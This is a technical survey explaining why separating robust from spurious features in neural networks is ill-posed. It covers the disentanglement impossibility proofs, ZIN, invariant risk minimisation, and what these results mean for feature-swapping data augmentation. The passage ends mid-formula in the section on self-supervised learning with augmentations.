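# Separating robust from biased features in neural networks: why the problem is ill-posed, and what that means for data augmentation

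## What robust and biased features are, and what separating them would mean

Debiased learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with misleading training data. An image classifier is trained on pictures labeled with what they show, by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. Sometimes an incidental property of the pictures correlates so closely with the labels that the classifier can match them using that property alone. It then fails on pictures where the property no longer matches the label. One family of methods tries to fix this by dividing what a network encodes about each picture into a trustworthy part and an untrustworthy part, but researchers disagree about whether that is possible.

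*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a training set in which most birds appear against blue sky. A robust feature is one whose link with the label holds when conditions change. Wings are a robust feature because they help to define a bird, whether it is in the air or on a lawn. The sky is a biased feature because it predicts "bird" in the training pictures but not reliably elsewhere. A bird in the sky is a bias-aligned example, because the biased feature points to the correct label. A bird on the grass is a bias-conflicting example, because the background points to a wrong one.

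Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) define dataset bias more formally in *Learning from Failure*. Each input has several attributes, one of which is the label y that the classifier should predict. A dataset is biased if another attribute b almost determines y, so that H(y | b) ≈ 0, and a classifier can settle on a rule that uses b instead of the intended attribute. Examples are bias-aligned if this unintended rule classifies them correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not.

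Robust features are also called "intrinsic", "core", "invariant" or "causal", and biased features are also called "spurious" or "shortcut" features. The definitions vary too. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) complain that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut. They find three in use: a feature that fails when the data distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny malicious changes to the input can overturn. Debiasing papers mostly use the first.

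That choice means that whether a feature is robust depends on pictures outside the training set. Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when their labels agree. If every bird in a collection had sky behind it and nothing else did, the sky would meet that definition within the collection as well as the wings would.

### Two words with other meanings

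"Robust feature" has a second, better-known sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging change to each input from a fixed set of permitted changes. These changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers still use the term this way, for instance in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

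A feature can be robust in one sense but not the other. Blue sky is probably robust in the adversarial sense, since no imperceptible change to an image can turn a sky into a lawn, yet it is the standard example of a biased feature. Conversely, Ilyas and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on adversarially fragile features could still do well on ordinary test images.

They also reported that they could "disentangle" robust from non-robust features. They took a network that had already learned to resist attacks and rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that network used. Their criterion was a set of permitted changes, which a researcher can write down and test on the available data. This does not directly answer the question about birds and sky, because no similar test, run on the training set alone, can establish whether a correlation will survive in new places.

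"Bias" is at least as overloaded. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) sorts its meanings into a taxonomy. Inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some functions over others, which every learner needs because infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset. Historical bias refers to social patterns that data reproduce and that people regard as unwanted. Debiased learning is about a third kind, dataset bias, and the paper's example is a collection where every snowmobile appears with snow. These meanings are related, since inductive bias helps to explain why a network learns the snow before the snowmobile, and the biased feature is sometimes a social category such as gender, though it can also be something as harmless as a background colour.

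### What splitting a representation would require

A deep network passes a picture through a sequence of layers. The last of these layers outputs a list of numbers, the network's representation of the picture, which a simple linear classifier turns into a label. Some papers, including *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), use "feature" to mean a single number in this list. In debiasing, the word usually means a property of the input, such as having wings. A network may spread one property over many numbers or mix several properties in one number.

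Splitting the representation means arranging it in two parts, one for the robust features and one for the biased features. Lee and colleagues train a separate encoder for each part. If the split succeeds, the representation is disentangled: changing the background alters only the biased part, and changing the bird to a truck alters only the robust part. One could then use feature swapping, which joins the robust part of one picture's representation to the biased part of another's, to create the birds on grass that the training set lacks.

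Separating robust from biased features requires more than accurate prediction. Let w be 1 if a picture shows wings and 0 if not, and let k be 1 if it shows sky and 0 if not. One network stores w and k separately. Another mixes them, storing u = w + k and v = w − k. Both codes hold the same information, and a linear classifier can recover the wings perfectly from either, since w = (u + v)/2. The two networks would therefore be equally accurate, even on pictures of birds standing on grass.

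In the first network, swapping the second number between a bird in the sky (w = 1, k = 1) and a truck on a road (w = 0, k = 0) changes the bird's code to (1, 0). This code represents a bird without sky, which is the missing bias-conflicting example. In the second network, v is 0 for both pictures, so the same swap changes nothing and the bird stays in the sky. A network could also predict very well while ignoring the background, and then it would have no biased part to swap.

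### Identifiable and ill-posed

Suppose two numbers add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and knowing the sum more precisely would not show which pair is correct.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value. The two numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone. A problem is ill-posed if its solution does not exist, is not unique or is unstable, and finding the two numbers from their sum is ill-posed because the solution is not unique. If we also know that the numbers differ by 4, they must be 3 and 7, but we still don't know which comes first. Similarly, a debiasing method might find two clean parts of a representation without determining which one is robust.

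### Three benchmark datasets

Most experiments on separating features use the same three datasets. In each, researchers chose the biased feature and how often it would predict the wrong label.

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. The label is the digit and the biased feature is its colour. In the version by Nam and colleagues, each digit is paired with a colour that most of its images have, so most zeros might be red. A bias-aligned image has a slightly varied shade of its digit's paired colour, and a bias-conflicting image has a shade of one of the other nine colours.

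Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. It pairs each class with one type of image damage. Most dogs, for example, have Gaussian blur. The label is the object and the biased feature is the damage. Nam and colleagues built two versions with different sets of ten corruptions, and Lee and colleagues chose another set of ten at the most severe level, so accuracies from different papers are not always comparable.

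BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) consists of real photographs of faces. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, selected 19,200 training images from the 70,000 in Flickr-Faces-HQ. The label is age and the biased feature is gender. Nearly all the young people (aged 10 to 29) are women, and nearly all the old people (aged 40 to 59) are men. In this first version, 1% of the images were bias-conflicting. Lee and colleagues reduced that to 0.5%, which later work uses.

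Bias-conflicting examples are very scarce in all three. These are the counts that Lee and colleagues give for their training sets, by the nominal share of bias-conflicting images:

| Dataset | Label | Biased feature | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 249 | 491 | 986 | 2,449 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of damage | 228 | 442 | 887 | 2,242 |
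| BFFHQ | age | gender | 96 | – | – | – |

At its hardest setting, Colored MNIST has 249 bias-conflicting images out of 55,000, or about 25 for each digit. BFFHQ has 96 bias-conflicting faces across both age groups.

The test sets break the correlation. In the test images for the two synthetic datasets, colour or damage no longer predicts the label. For BFFHQ, Lee and colleagues test only on bias-conflicting faces, because a classifier that judged age purely by gender would get half of a balanced test set right.

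Whether a feature such as colour is biased depends on the classifier's task, and a biased feature does harm only in some cases. Nam and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images. When the target was the digit, accuracy on the unbiased test was 50.3%, against 96.4% for networks trained on unbiased data. When the target was the colour and the digit was the correlated attribute, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the figures were 22.7% against 80.0% when the target was the object, and 98.3% against 99.6% when it was the corruption. Nam and colleagues concluded that a correlated attribute misleads a network when it is easier to learn than the target. Many later methods rely on the resulting easy-to-learn assumption, that networks learn biased features earlier in training than robust ones.

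In the benchmarks, the robust feature also fits the labels better than the biased one, which may not be true of natural data. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape fits every label, while its colour fits perhaps 99% of them. Choosing the better-fitting feature would identify the robust one, but only because the designers based the labels on shape. Where labels contain errors, or the robust feature is an imperfect guide to them, the biased feature might fit better.

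### The objection

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes blending pairs of existing training images instead of splitting their representations. Its review of earlier work describes the swapping method of Lee and colleagues and remarks, in one sentence, that disentanglement is "an ill-posed problem in itself" and "a challenge with real-world data". For the first claim it cites a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, which contains an impossibility theorem about disentanglement without labels. It cites nothing for the second, but later points to its own results, where its lead over swapping was much larger on BFFHQ than on Colored MNIST.

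The two halves are different kinds of claim. The first is the logical claim that the data, without further assumptions, do not determine one correct split. Only a mathematical argument can settle it, such as a proof that two different splits would produce exactly the same data, or that some added assumption leaves only one. Good benchmark scores cannot refute it, because a method may succeed through an assumption that happens to be true of the benchmark. The cited theorem also may not cover the swapping method, because that method uses class labels.

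The second half is about practice, and a proof cannot settle it. A problem with no unique solution in general may still be manageable if real images tend to satisfy the assumption that a method needs. The relevant evidence comes from correlations that researchers did not add to the data themselves. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied instead on metal tokens in the scans, which differed between hospitals. Experiments on data like these are stronger evidence than another result on coloured digits, especially if someone has recorded the biased feature so that others can check the outcome. Measurements inside trained networks are also relevant, since they can test whether the "robust" part is free of the biased feature.

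The two camps are closer than the remark suggests. Lee and colleagues had already acknowledged that complete disentanglement "remains challenging" for their method, which they attributed to the scarcity of bias-conflicting examples and the entanglement of attributes such as age and gender in real images. Hwang and colleagues also have to identify which examples share a biased feature. They call that task "ill-defined" when all the data come from a single distribution, and they get around it with the same assumption that biased features are easy to learn. In their limitations section, they concede that this assumption may be false, that their "semi-synthetic" datasets are constructed to satisfy it, and that their results therefore do not indicate broad applicability to real data.

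## Proofs that the data do not say which feature is causal

The theorem that Hwang and colleagues cite comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). It does not cover learning with labels, but it is the simplest case of two different explanations fitting the same data perfectly.

### Mixed factors that produce the same pictures

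Locatello and colleagues assume that each picture is generated in two steps. First, hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as the size and brightness of an object, are drawn at random. Then these factors are turned into a picture x. A learning algorithm receives many pictures but never the factors, and it tries to find a code that represents each factor in a separate part.

The theorem applies when there are at least two factors and they are independent, which means that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Under these conditions there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that turn the old factors into an equal number of new ones and have two properties:

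- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u. In words, a change in any one old factor changes all the new factors.
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u. In words, the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

Because f is one-to-one, a second process could draw the new factors, convert them back into the old ones and then produce the picture as before. Both processes yield the same pictures equally often. A code that separates one set of factors mixes the other set, and a learner that sees only pictures has no grounds for choosing between the two codes. Even infinite data would not help, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

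The proof is easiest to see with two factors that have independent standard Gaussian distributions. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, because the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The rotated cloud looks the same as the original. Each new factor has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because the factors are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. But ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ each mix size and brightness equally. Rotating by any other angle also leaves the cloud looking the same, and it mixes the two factors unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps them or flips their signs.

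Most factors are not Gaussian. Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond, so simple rotation would give the game away. Locatello and colleagues get around this in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, gᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ v). Every factor is now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Call this function h.
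3. Multiply the list by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The function is f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))). Only the multiplication by A mixes the factors, and it leaves the round Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the last two steps restore the original distribution. Infinitely many matrices A work. With two factors, one choice has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, f then leaves (0.50, 0.50) where it is but sends (0.50, 0.84) to about (0.21, 0.27), so changing only the second old factor changes both new ones.

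Locatello and colleagues say that the theorem should not surprise readers who know the older literature on separating mixed signals, and that it does not make the task hopeless in practice. The theorem covers arbitrary processes, while the real world may have structure that a method can exploit if its inductive bias, or built-in preference, suits the data.

### Twelve thousand models

To test whether existing methods had suitable preferences, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images. They used six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. Each method adds a penalty meant to encourage separate factors. They tried six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds (arbitrary starting points for training). They knew the true factors in these images,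 so they could measure how well each code separated them, using six different scores.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Some of the models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without knowing the true factors. Observable quantities, such as the error in rebuilding the pictures, were of little use. The researchers also took the settings that had scored best in one case and applied them in another. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. That fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score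 was also different. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, with the same conclusion.

### Why this theorem does not quite fit

Unlike the debiasing problem, the theorem involves no labels and assumes that the factors are independent. A biased dataset is a problem because its factors are correlated.

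A learner can use labels to detect a wrong split into factors. Suppose the label depends only on z₁. After the 45-degree rotation, both new factors predict the label, so a learner could reject the rotated code by requiring one factor to be unrelated to the label. This test doesn't work on a biased dataset, because the biased feature also predicts the label.

The rotation argument can in fact survive both changes, at least in a special case. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Let z₁ have an average of y and z₂ an average of 2y, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 around each. Both factors now predict the label, and they are correlated across the dataset. Replace them with

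ẑ₁ = −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

The averages are still y and 2y, and the noise is still independent with variance 1. The new factors therefore have the same joint distribution with the label as the old ones, although each new factor mixes both old ones. Labels rule out most of the alternatives that the original theorem allows, because most rotations would change the averages, but they do not rule out this one.

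Correlation causes another difficulty for the methods in the big study. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. A model that treats the two as independent will generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, and so fit the data badly. They prove that a model whose code has independent parts can match the distribution of correlated data only if the code mixes the true factors. The correct code therefore fits correlated data worse than a mixed one does, whereas with independent factors it is one of infinitely many codes that fit equally well.

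Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to check this. They trained 180 of them on images in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Even the one with the best separation score used two numbers that each mixed size with angle.

According to *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), correlated factors cannot be put into statistically independent parts of a code, even with labels for every factor. For example, if most zeros are red, an accurate record of colour carries information about the digit. These results count only against methods that require independence, so they do not show that every method must fail.

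### Two stories, one table

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a result that fits debiasing much better. Their data have labels, and both features may predict the label. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because the link between the label and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. They call all other features spurious. They also assume that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the spurious feature relates to the label in different ways. The learner receives the pooled data with no record of which environment each example came from.

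Their example has two classes and two binary features, such as the shape and colour of a digit. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. There are two equally sized environments and two possible accounts of them.

In the first story, shape causes the label. The label copies the shape with 75% probability in both environments, and the colour then copies the label with 80% probability in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second story, colour causes the label. The label copies the colour with 85% probability in both environments, and the shape then copies the label with 80% probability in one environment and 70% in the other.

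Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of each kind of example. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600 of the examples in the first environment of the first story.

| What matches the label | Shape is the cause: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Colour is the cause: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data, either story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
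| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The environments differ between the stories, but the pooled data are exactly the same. A learner that receives only the pooled data must therefore behave the same way whichever story is true.

This matters once the correlation changes. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, while the causal feature is as reliable as before. The accuracies of three simple rules would be:

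| Rule | Training data | New environment if shape is the cause | New environment if colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Follow the colour | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| Follow both when they agree, otherwise toss a coin | 80% | 42.5% | 47.5% |

Predicting from colour alone is the most accurate rule possible on the training data. When the two features disagree, colour is right almost twice as often as shape (0.2125 against 0.1125), so also using shape does not improve accuracy. But the colour rule performs very badly if shape is the cause. Whichever feature is the cause, hedging between the two is worse than guessing.

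### The same experiment with images

Lin and colleagues then illustrated both cases with handwritten digits. The first dataset, CMNIST, is an existing two-class set of red and green digits, different from the ten-colour version described earlier, in which the label depends on shape. In the second, which they named MCOLOR, the label depends on colour and shape is the spurious feature. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

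Lin and colleagues compared four ways of training a network. Standard training minimises the average error and does not correct for bias. LfF (*Learning from Failure*) gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) estimates the environments from the errors of a standard network. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) searches for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and it was the only method given the true environments. For comparison, they also trained a network on the causal feature alone.

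| Method | CMNIST training accuracy | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR training accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Causal feature only | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Standard training and LfF mostly relied on colour in both datasets, and EIIL relied on shape in both, so each did well on one test and badly on the other. Only IRM relied on the right feature in both datasets.

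Standard training reached nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets (86.4% and 86.3%), although its test accuracies were more than 65 percentage points apart. A single benchmark can also be misleading. EIIL favoured shape over colour in this setting, which happens to improve test accuracy on CMNIST. Results on CMNIST alone would therefore make EIIL look slightly better than IRM and wrongly suggest that it had learned to do without the environments.

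Anyone looking at MCOLOR would find its labels odd because they already know, from outside the dataset, that real digits are defined by their shape. A researcher looking at an unfamiliar medical scan, for example, may not have equivalent knowledge.

### The general proof

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to other distributions. Let X_v be the causal features, X_s the spurious ones, Y the label and X the picture, which contains X_v and X_s in scrambled form. For any pooled distribution P(X, Y) that meets the condition "P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0", there is another pair, X′_v and X′_s, that generates the same P(X, Y) when combined with some random noise. In this pair, X′_v differs from X_v and includes at least part of X_s.

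The condition is loosely written, since P(X_s, Y) is a distribution, not a number that could be zero. It presumably means that the spurious feature must be statistically dependent on the label. Otherwise the construction would still reproduce the data, but the supposed new cause would have no effect on the label.

The proof, in their Appendix B.1, starts with the case where Y and X_v are single numbers. In terms of shape and colour, it builds the alternative story like this:

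1. Make colour the cause by setting X′_v = X_s.
2. Generate the label from the colour. Draw a number η₁ evenly between 0 and 1, and read off the label at that percentile among examples of the same colour: Y′ = F⁻¹(η₁), where F is the cumulative distribution of Y given X_s. Each colour now has the right mixture of labels.
3. Generate the shape from the colour and the label in the same way, using a second random number η₂.

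The result has the distribution P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s), which equals P(X_v, X_s, Y) by the chain rule of probability. A final step builds the picture from shape and colour as before. If there are several causal features, the proof treats just one of them as spurious and treats the spurious features as causal in its place.

The theorem depends on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. The order distinguishes a cause from an effect here, and the distribution does not determine that order. The argument works for both class labels and continuous labels.

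The proof matches the pooled data but never constructs the environments of the alternative story, so it does not show that the new "spurious" feature varies between them. The worked example does show this variation. In other cases, it is usually easy to arrange by making the link between label and shape slightly stronger in one environment and slightly weaker in the other.

The exception is when shape fits every label, as in the ten-colour Colored MNIST. Shape's accuracy then averages 100%, so it cannot vary within the training data. But the same training set could arise if colour caused the label with 99% reliability and shape copied the label, perfectly in the training set but perhaps not elsewhere, though that would be a strange arrangement.

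Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a model with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. They prove that if the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data from these environments can identify the causal features, even if the learner knows which environment each example came from. They also argue that in some cases where the data do identify the causal features, finding them may take an impractical amount of computation. This argument depends on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem.

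### If a method gets the parts the wrong way round

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as diagrams of the atoms and bonds in a molecule. In their example, a causal piece and a spurious piece of the graph each match the label 80% of the time in the pooled data. Swapping the roles of the two pieces would not change the data available to the learner. They too call the problem "ill-posed".

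They also work out what happens to data augmentation when a method mistakes the spurious feature for the causal one. The figures are the same as before, and shape is the true cause. The method combines the colour of one example with the shape of another, and keeps the label of the first because it treats colour as the robust feature. In the new examples, colour still matches the label 85% of the time, but shape matches it only 50% of the time because it now comes from a random example. The augmentation has removed the causal link and kept the bias, which is worse than not augmenting at all.

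Chen and colleagues propose to avoid the impossibility by assuming that the causal and spurious parts never have equally strong links with the label, and that the same part has the stronger link in every environment. This excludes their own 80% example. They write that it also resolves the counterexample by Lin and colleagues, but it does not seem to be enough for the version with shape and colour. If shape is the cause, colour has the stronger link in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75%). If colour is the cause, it again has the stronger link in both (85%, against 80% and 70%). Both explanations satisfy the assumption and lead to the same pooled data, so a learner would also need to know whether the stronger feature is the causal one.

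### What a built-in preference can do

These proofs show that something other than the data must determine which feature a debiasing method relies on, but they do not show that the method will rely on the wrong one. Locatello and colleagues accept that a model may "naturally converge" to the true factors because of its inductive biases, and Lin and colleagues think that such biases explain why existing methods succeed where they do. LfF and EIIL both need a first network that relies mainly on the spurious feature, so that a second network can learn to avoid it.

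EIIL improves accuracy on some data and reduces it on other data. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues generated artificial examples with one causal and one spurious feature and measured accuracy in the worst of four test environments. When the spurious feature matched the label about 95% of the time in training and the causal feature 80%, EIIL raised the worst accuracy from 7.6%, under standard training, to 59.4%. When the spurious feature matched about 85% of the time and the causal feature 90%, EIIL lowered the worst accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%, probably because the first network had also learned the causal feature and EIIL therefore discouraged its use.

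Hwang and colleagues face the same risk with SelecMix because it also relies on the easy-to-learn assumption. They admit that they do not know how to tell in advance when the assumption holds, and that if it is false, their method could make a network more dependent on the biased feature. Testing on held-out training data would not reveal the mistake, because those examples contain the same correlation.

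## Extra information that makes the separation possible

A learner that receives only pooled pictures and labels cannot tell which feature is robust. Extra information, such as a record of where each picture came from or pairs of pictures that show the same object, sometimes makes this possible. Researchers have proved that several kinds of extra information make the robust features identifiable under certain assumptions. The proofs differ in how plausible their assumptions are and in who would have to know that they hold.

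### Known environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and green differs between the countries, which suggests that it is spurious, whereas a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Researchers usually shuffle their data together before training, which removes this information.

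Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the clue. Let Φ be the part of a network that turns a picture into a representation, w the classifier that turns the representation into a label, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment

"Best" takes the classifier's confidence into account. In the shape and colour example, following colour was the most accurate rule in both environments, even when shape was the cause. But the right confidence in colour was 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour was best in both. The right confidence in shape was 75% in both, so IRM would keep shape. If colour was the cause, IRM would keep colour for the same reason.

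The exact problem is hard to solve, because each candidate representation requires a search for the best classifier in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty instead:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇ taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, w is a number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If slightly stronger or weaker predictions would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, the pooled rate, is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other.

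Arjovsky and colleagues needed only two training environments for IRM to learn to rely mainly on shape in the two-class coloured digits. But their theorem, which covers linear mixtures of robust and biased features, requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. They could not prove a nonlinear version.

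Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived a more exact requirement. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature has Gaussian noise around an average proportional to y. For a given y, the averages of the robust features are the same in every environment, while those of the biased features depend on the environment. Even with unlimited data from each environment and linearly mixed features, IRM's best solution is the purely robust predictor if and only if there are more environments than biased feature dimensions.

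Suppose the label y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the biased features are the greenness and brightness of the background, with equal noise. In the first country greenness averages 3y and brightness y, and in the second greenness averages y and brightness 3y. Each feature's average differs between the countries, but their sum averages 4y in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, and IRM will use the sum because it improves accuracy. In a new country where the camels have the bright green backgrounds, the sum indicates the wrong animal. A third training country with averages of 2y and y would have ruled out the sum, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same average in all three.

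Photographs have many incidental properties, so Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far fewer environments than biased features. In that case, a predictor that uses only biased features can satisfy IRM's condition and even make fewer errors than the robust one, if the biased signal is strong enough. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another objective that does not assume two-valued labels or Gaussian noise, but its linear guarantee still requires more environments than biased dimensions.

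More environments may not help when pictures depend nonlinearly on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the biased features in pictures typical of the training environments, and uses them as standard training would in all other pictures. With 100 biased features, one version of this predictor uses them on at most e^(−12.5) of the training data, or about four pictures in a million, so the IRM penalty is tiny. But in a sufficiently different environment, it uses them on almost every picture. If the biased correlations are strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

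This proves that the practical version of IRM cannot rule out such a predictor, but not that training would produce one. The coloured-digit problem is also nonlinear, and two environments were enough there, presumably because networks do not easily learn such a contrived rule. If so, IRM's success on that problem depended on both inductive bias and the environments. IRM also provides only the robust part of a representation, but feature swapping needs a biased part too.

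### Times, places and other side information

A researcher without recorded environments cannot simply make some up. Two random halves of a dataset contain the same correlations, and a division by some arbitrary variable can destroy the stable link that IRM needs. Lin and colleagues therefore use side information Z, such as the time or place of each photograph, to construct environments. Their method, ZIN, trains a function ρ that assigns each example to one or more of K environments on the basis of Z alone. The objective is

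min over Φ, w and max over ρ, w₁…w_K of R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) ]

R is the overall error, Rₖ is the error in environment k, and wₖ is a specialist classifier for that environment. The bracket measures how much better wₖ does than the shared classifier w. Training adjusts ρ to make this gap as large as possible and Φ to make it small, so the representation has to be stable even under the division with the largest gap that Z allows.

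ZIN identifies the robust features X_v under two conditions. Both conditions use the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known.

- **Robust features stay stable:** H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the robust features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
- **Biased features vary:** for each biased feature X_s, there is some ρ for which H(Y | X_s) exceeds H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) by at least a fixed positive amount.

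Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient. Without stability, ZIN discards some robust features, and it keeps any biased feature that never varies. The proofs cover robust and biased features that are separate inputs, and they extend to linear transformations, but not to the nonlinear networks that researchers use on photographs.

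The stability condition also explains why environments made from the pictures and labels themselves, as in EIIL, come with no guarantee. For example, we could put every example whose shape matches its label in one environment and the rest in another. Shape would then predict the label correctly 100% of the time in the first and 0% in the second, so even a true cause would look unstable.

Choosing Z requires some causal knowledge, because Z must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label. Lin and colleagues trained networks to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Standard training reached 58.3%, ZIN with climate as Z reached 62.5%, and ZIN with location as Z reached 66.1%. They attribute the lower result with climate to the information climate carries about the land cover itself. EIIL reached 64.8% with no side information, so its assumption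 about biased features may have been true here.

ZIN was also tested on predicting whether people in photographs were smiling, in a dataset where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% both with standard training and with ZIN using one other recorded attribute. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which are probably more noticeable on a smiling face, so the stability condition may have failed even though accuracy improved.

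### Pairs of pictures

In their paper's closing dialogue, Arjovsky and colleagues contrast IRM, which is meant to discover unknown invariances, with data augmentation, which enforces known ones. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) make the strongest theoretical case for augmentation in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They study networks that learn without labels by giving similar representations to a picture and an altered copy, such as a cropped or recoloured one.

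Let the picture be x = f(c, s), where c is the content and s the style. The altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a different style. Content and style may be correlated, and content may even cause style. The theorem assumes that:

- f is smooth and reversible, so that each picture determines its content and style;
- practically every combination of content and style is possible, however rare;
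- every style variable changes in some of the copies, and can take a range of nearby values when it does.

Now take a smooth encoder g with as many outputs as there are content variables, and minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

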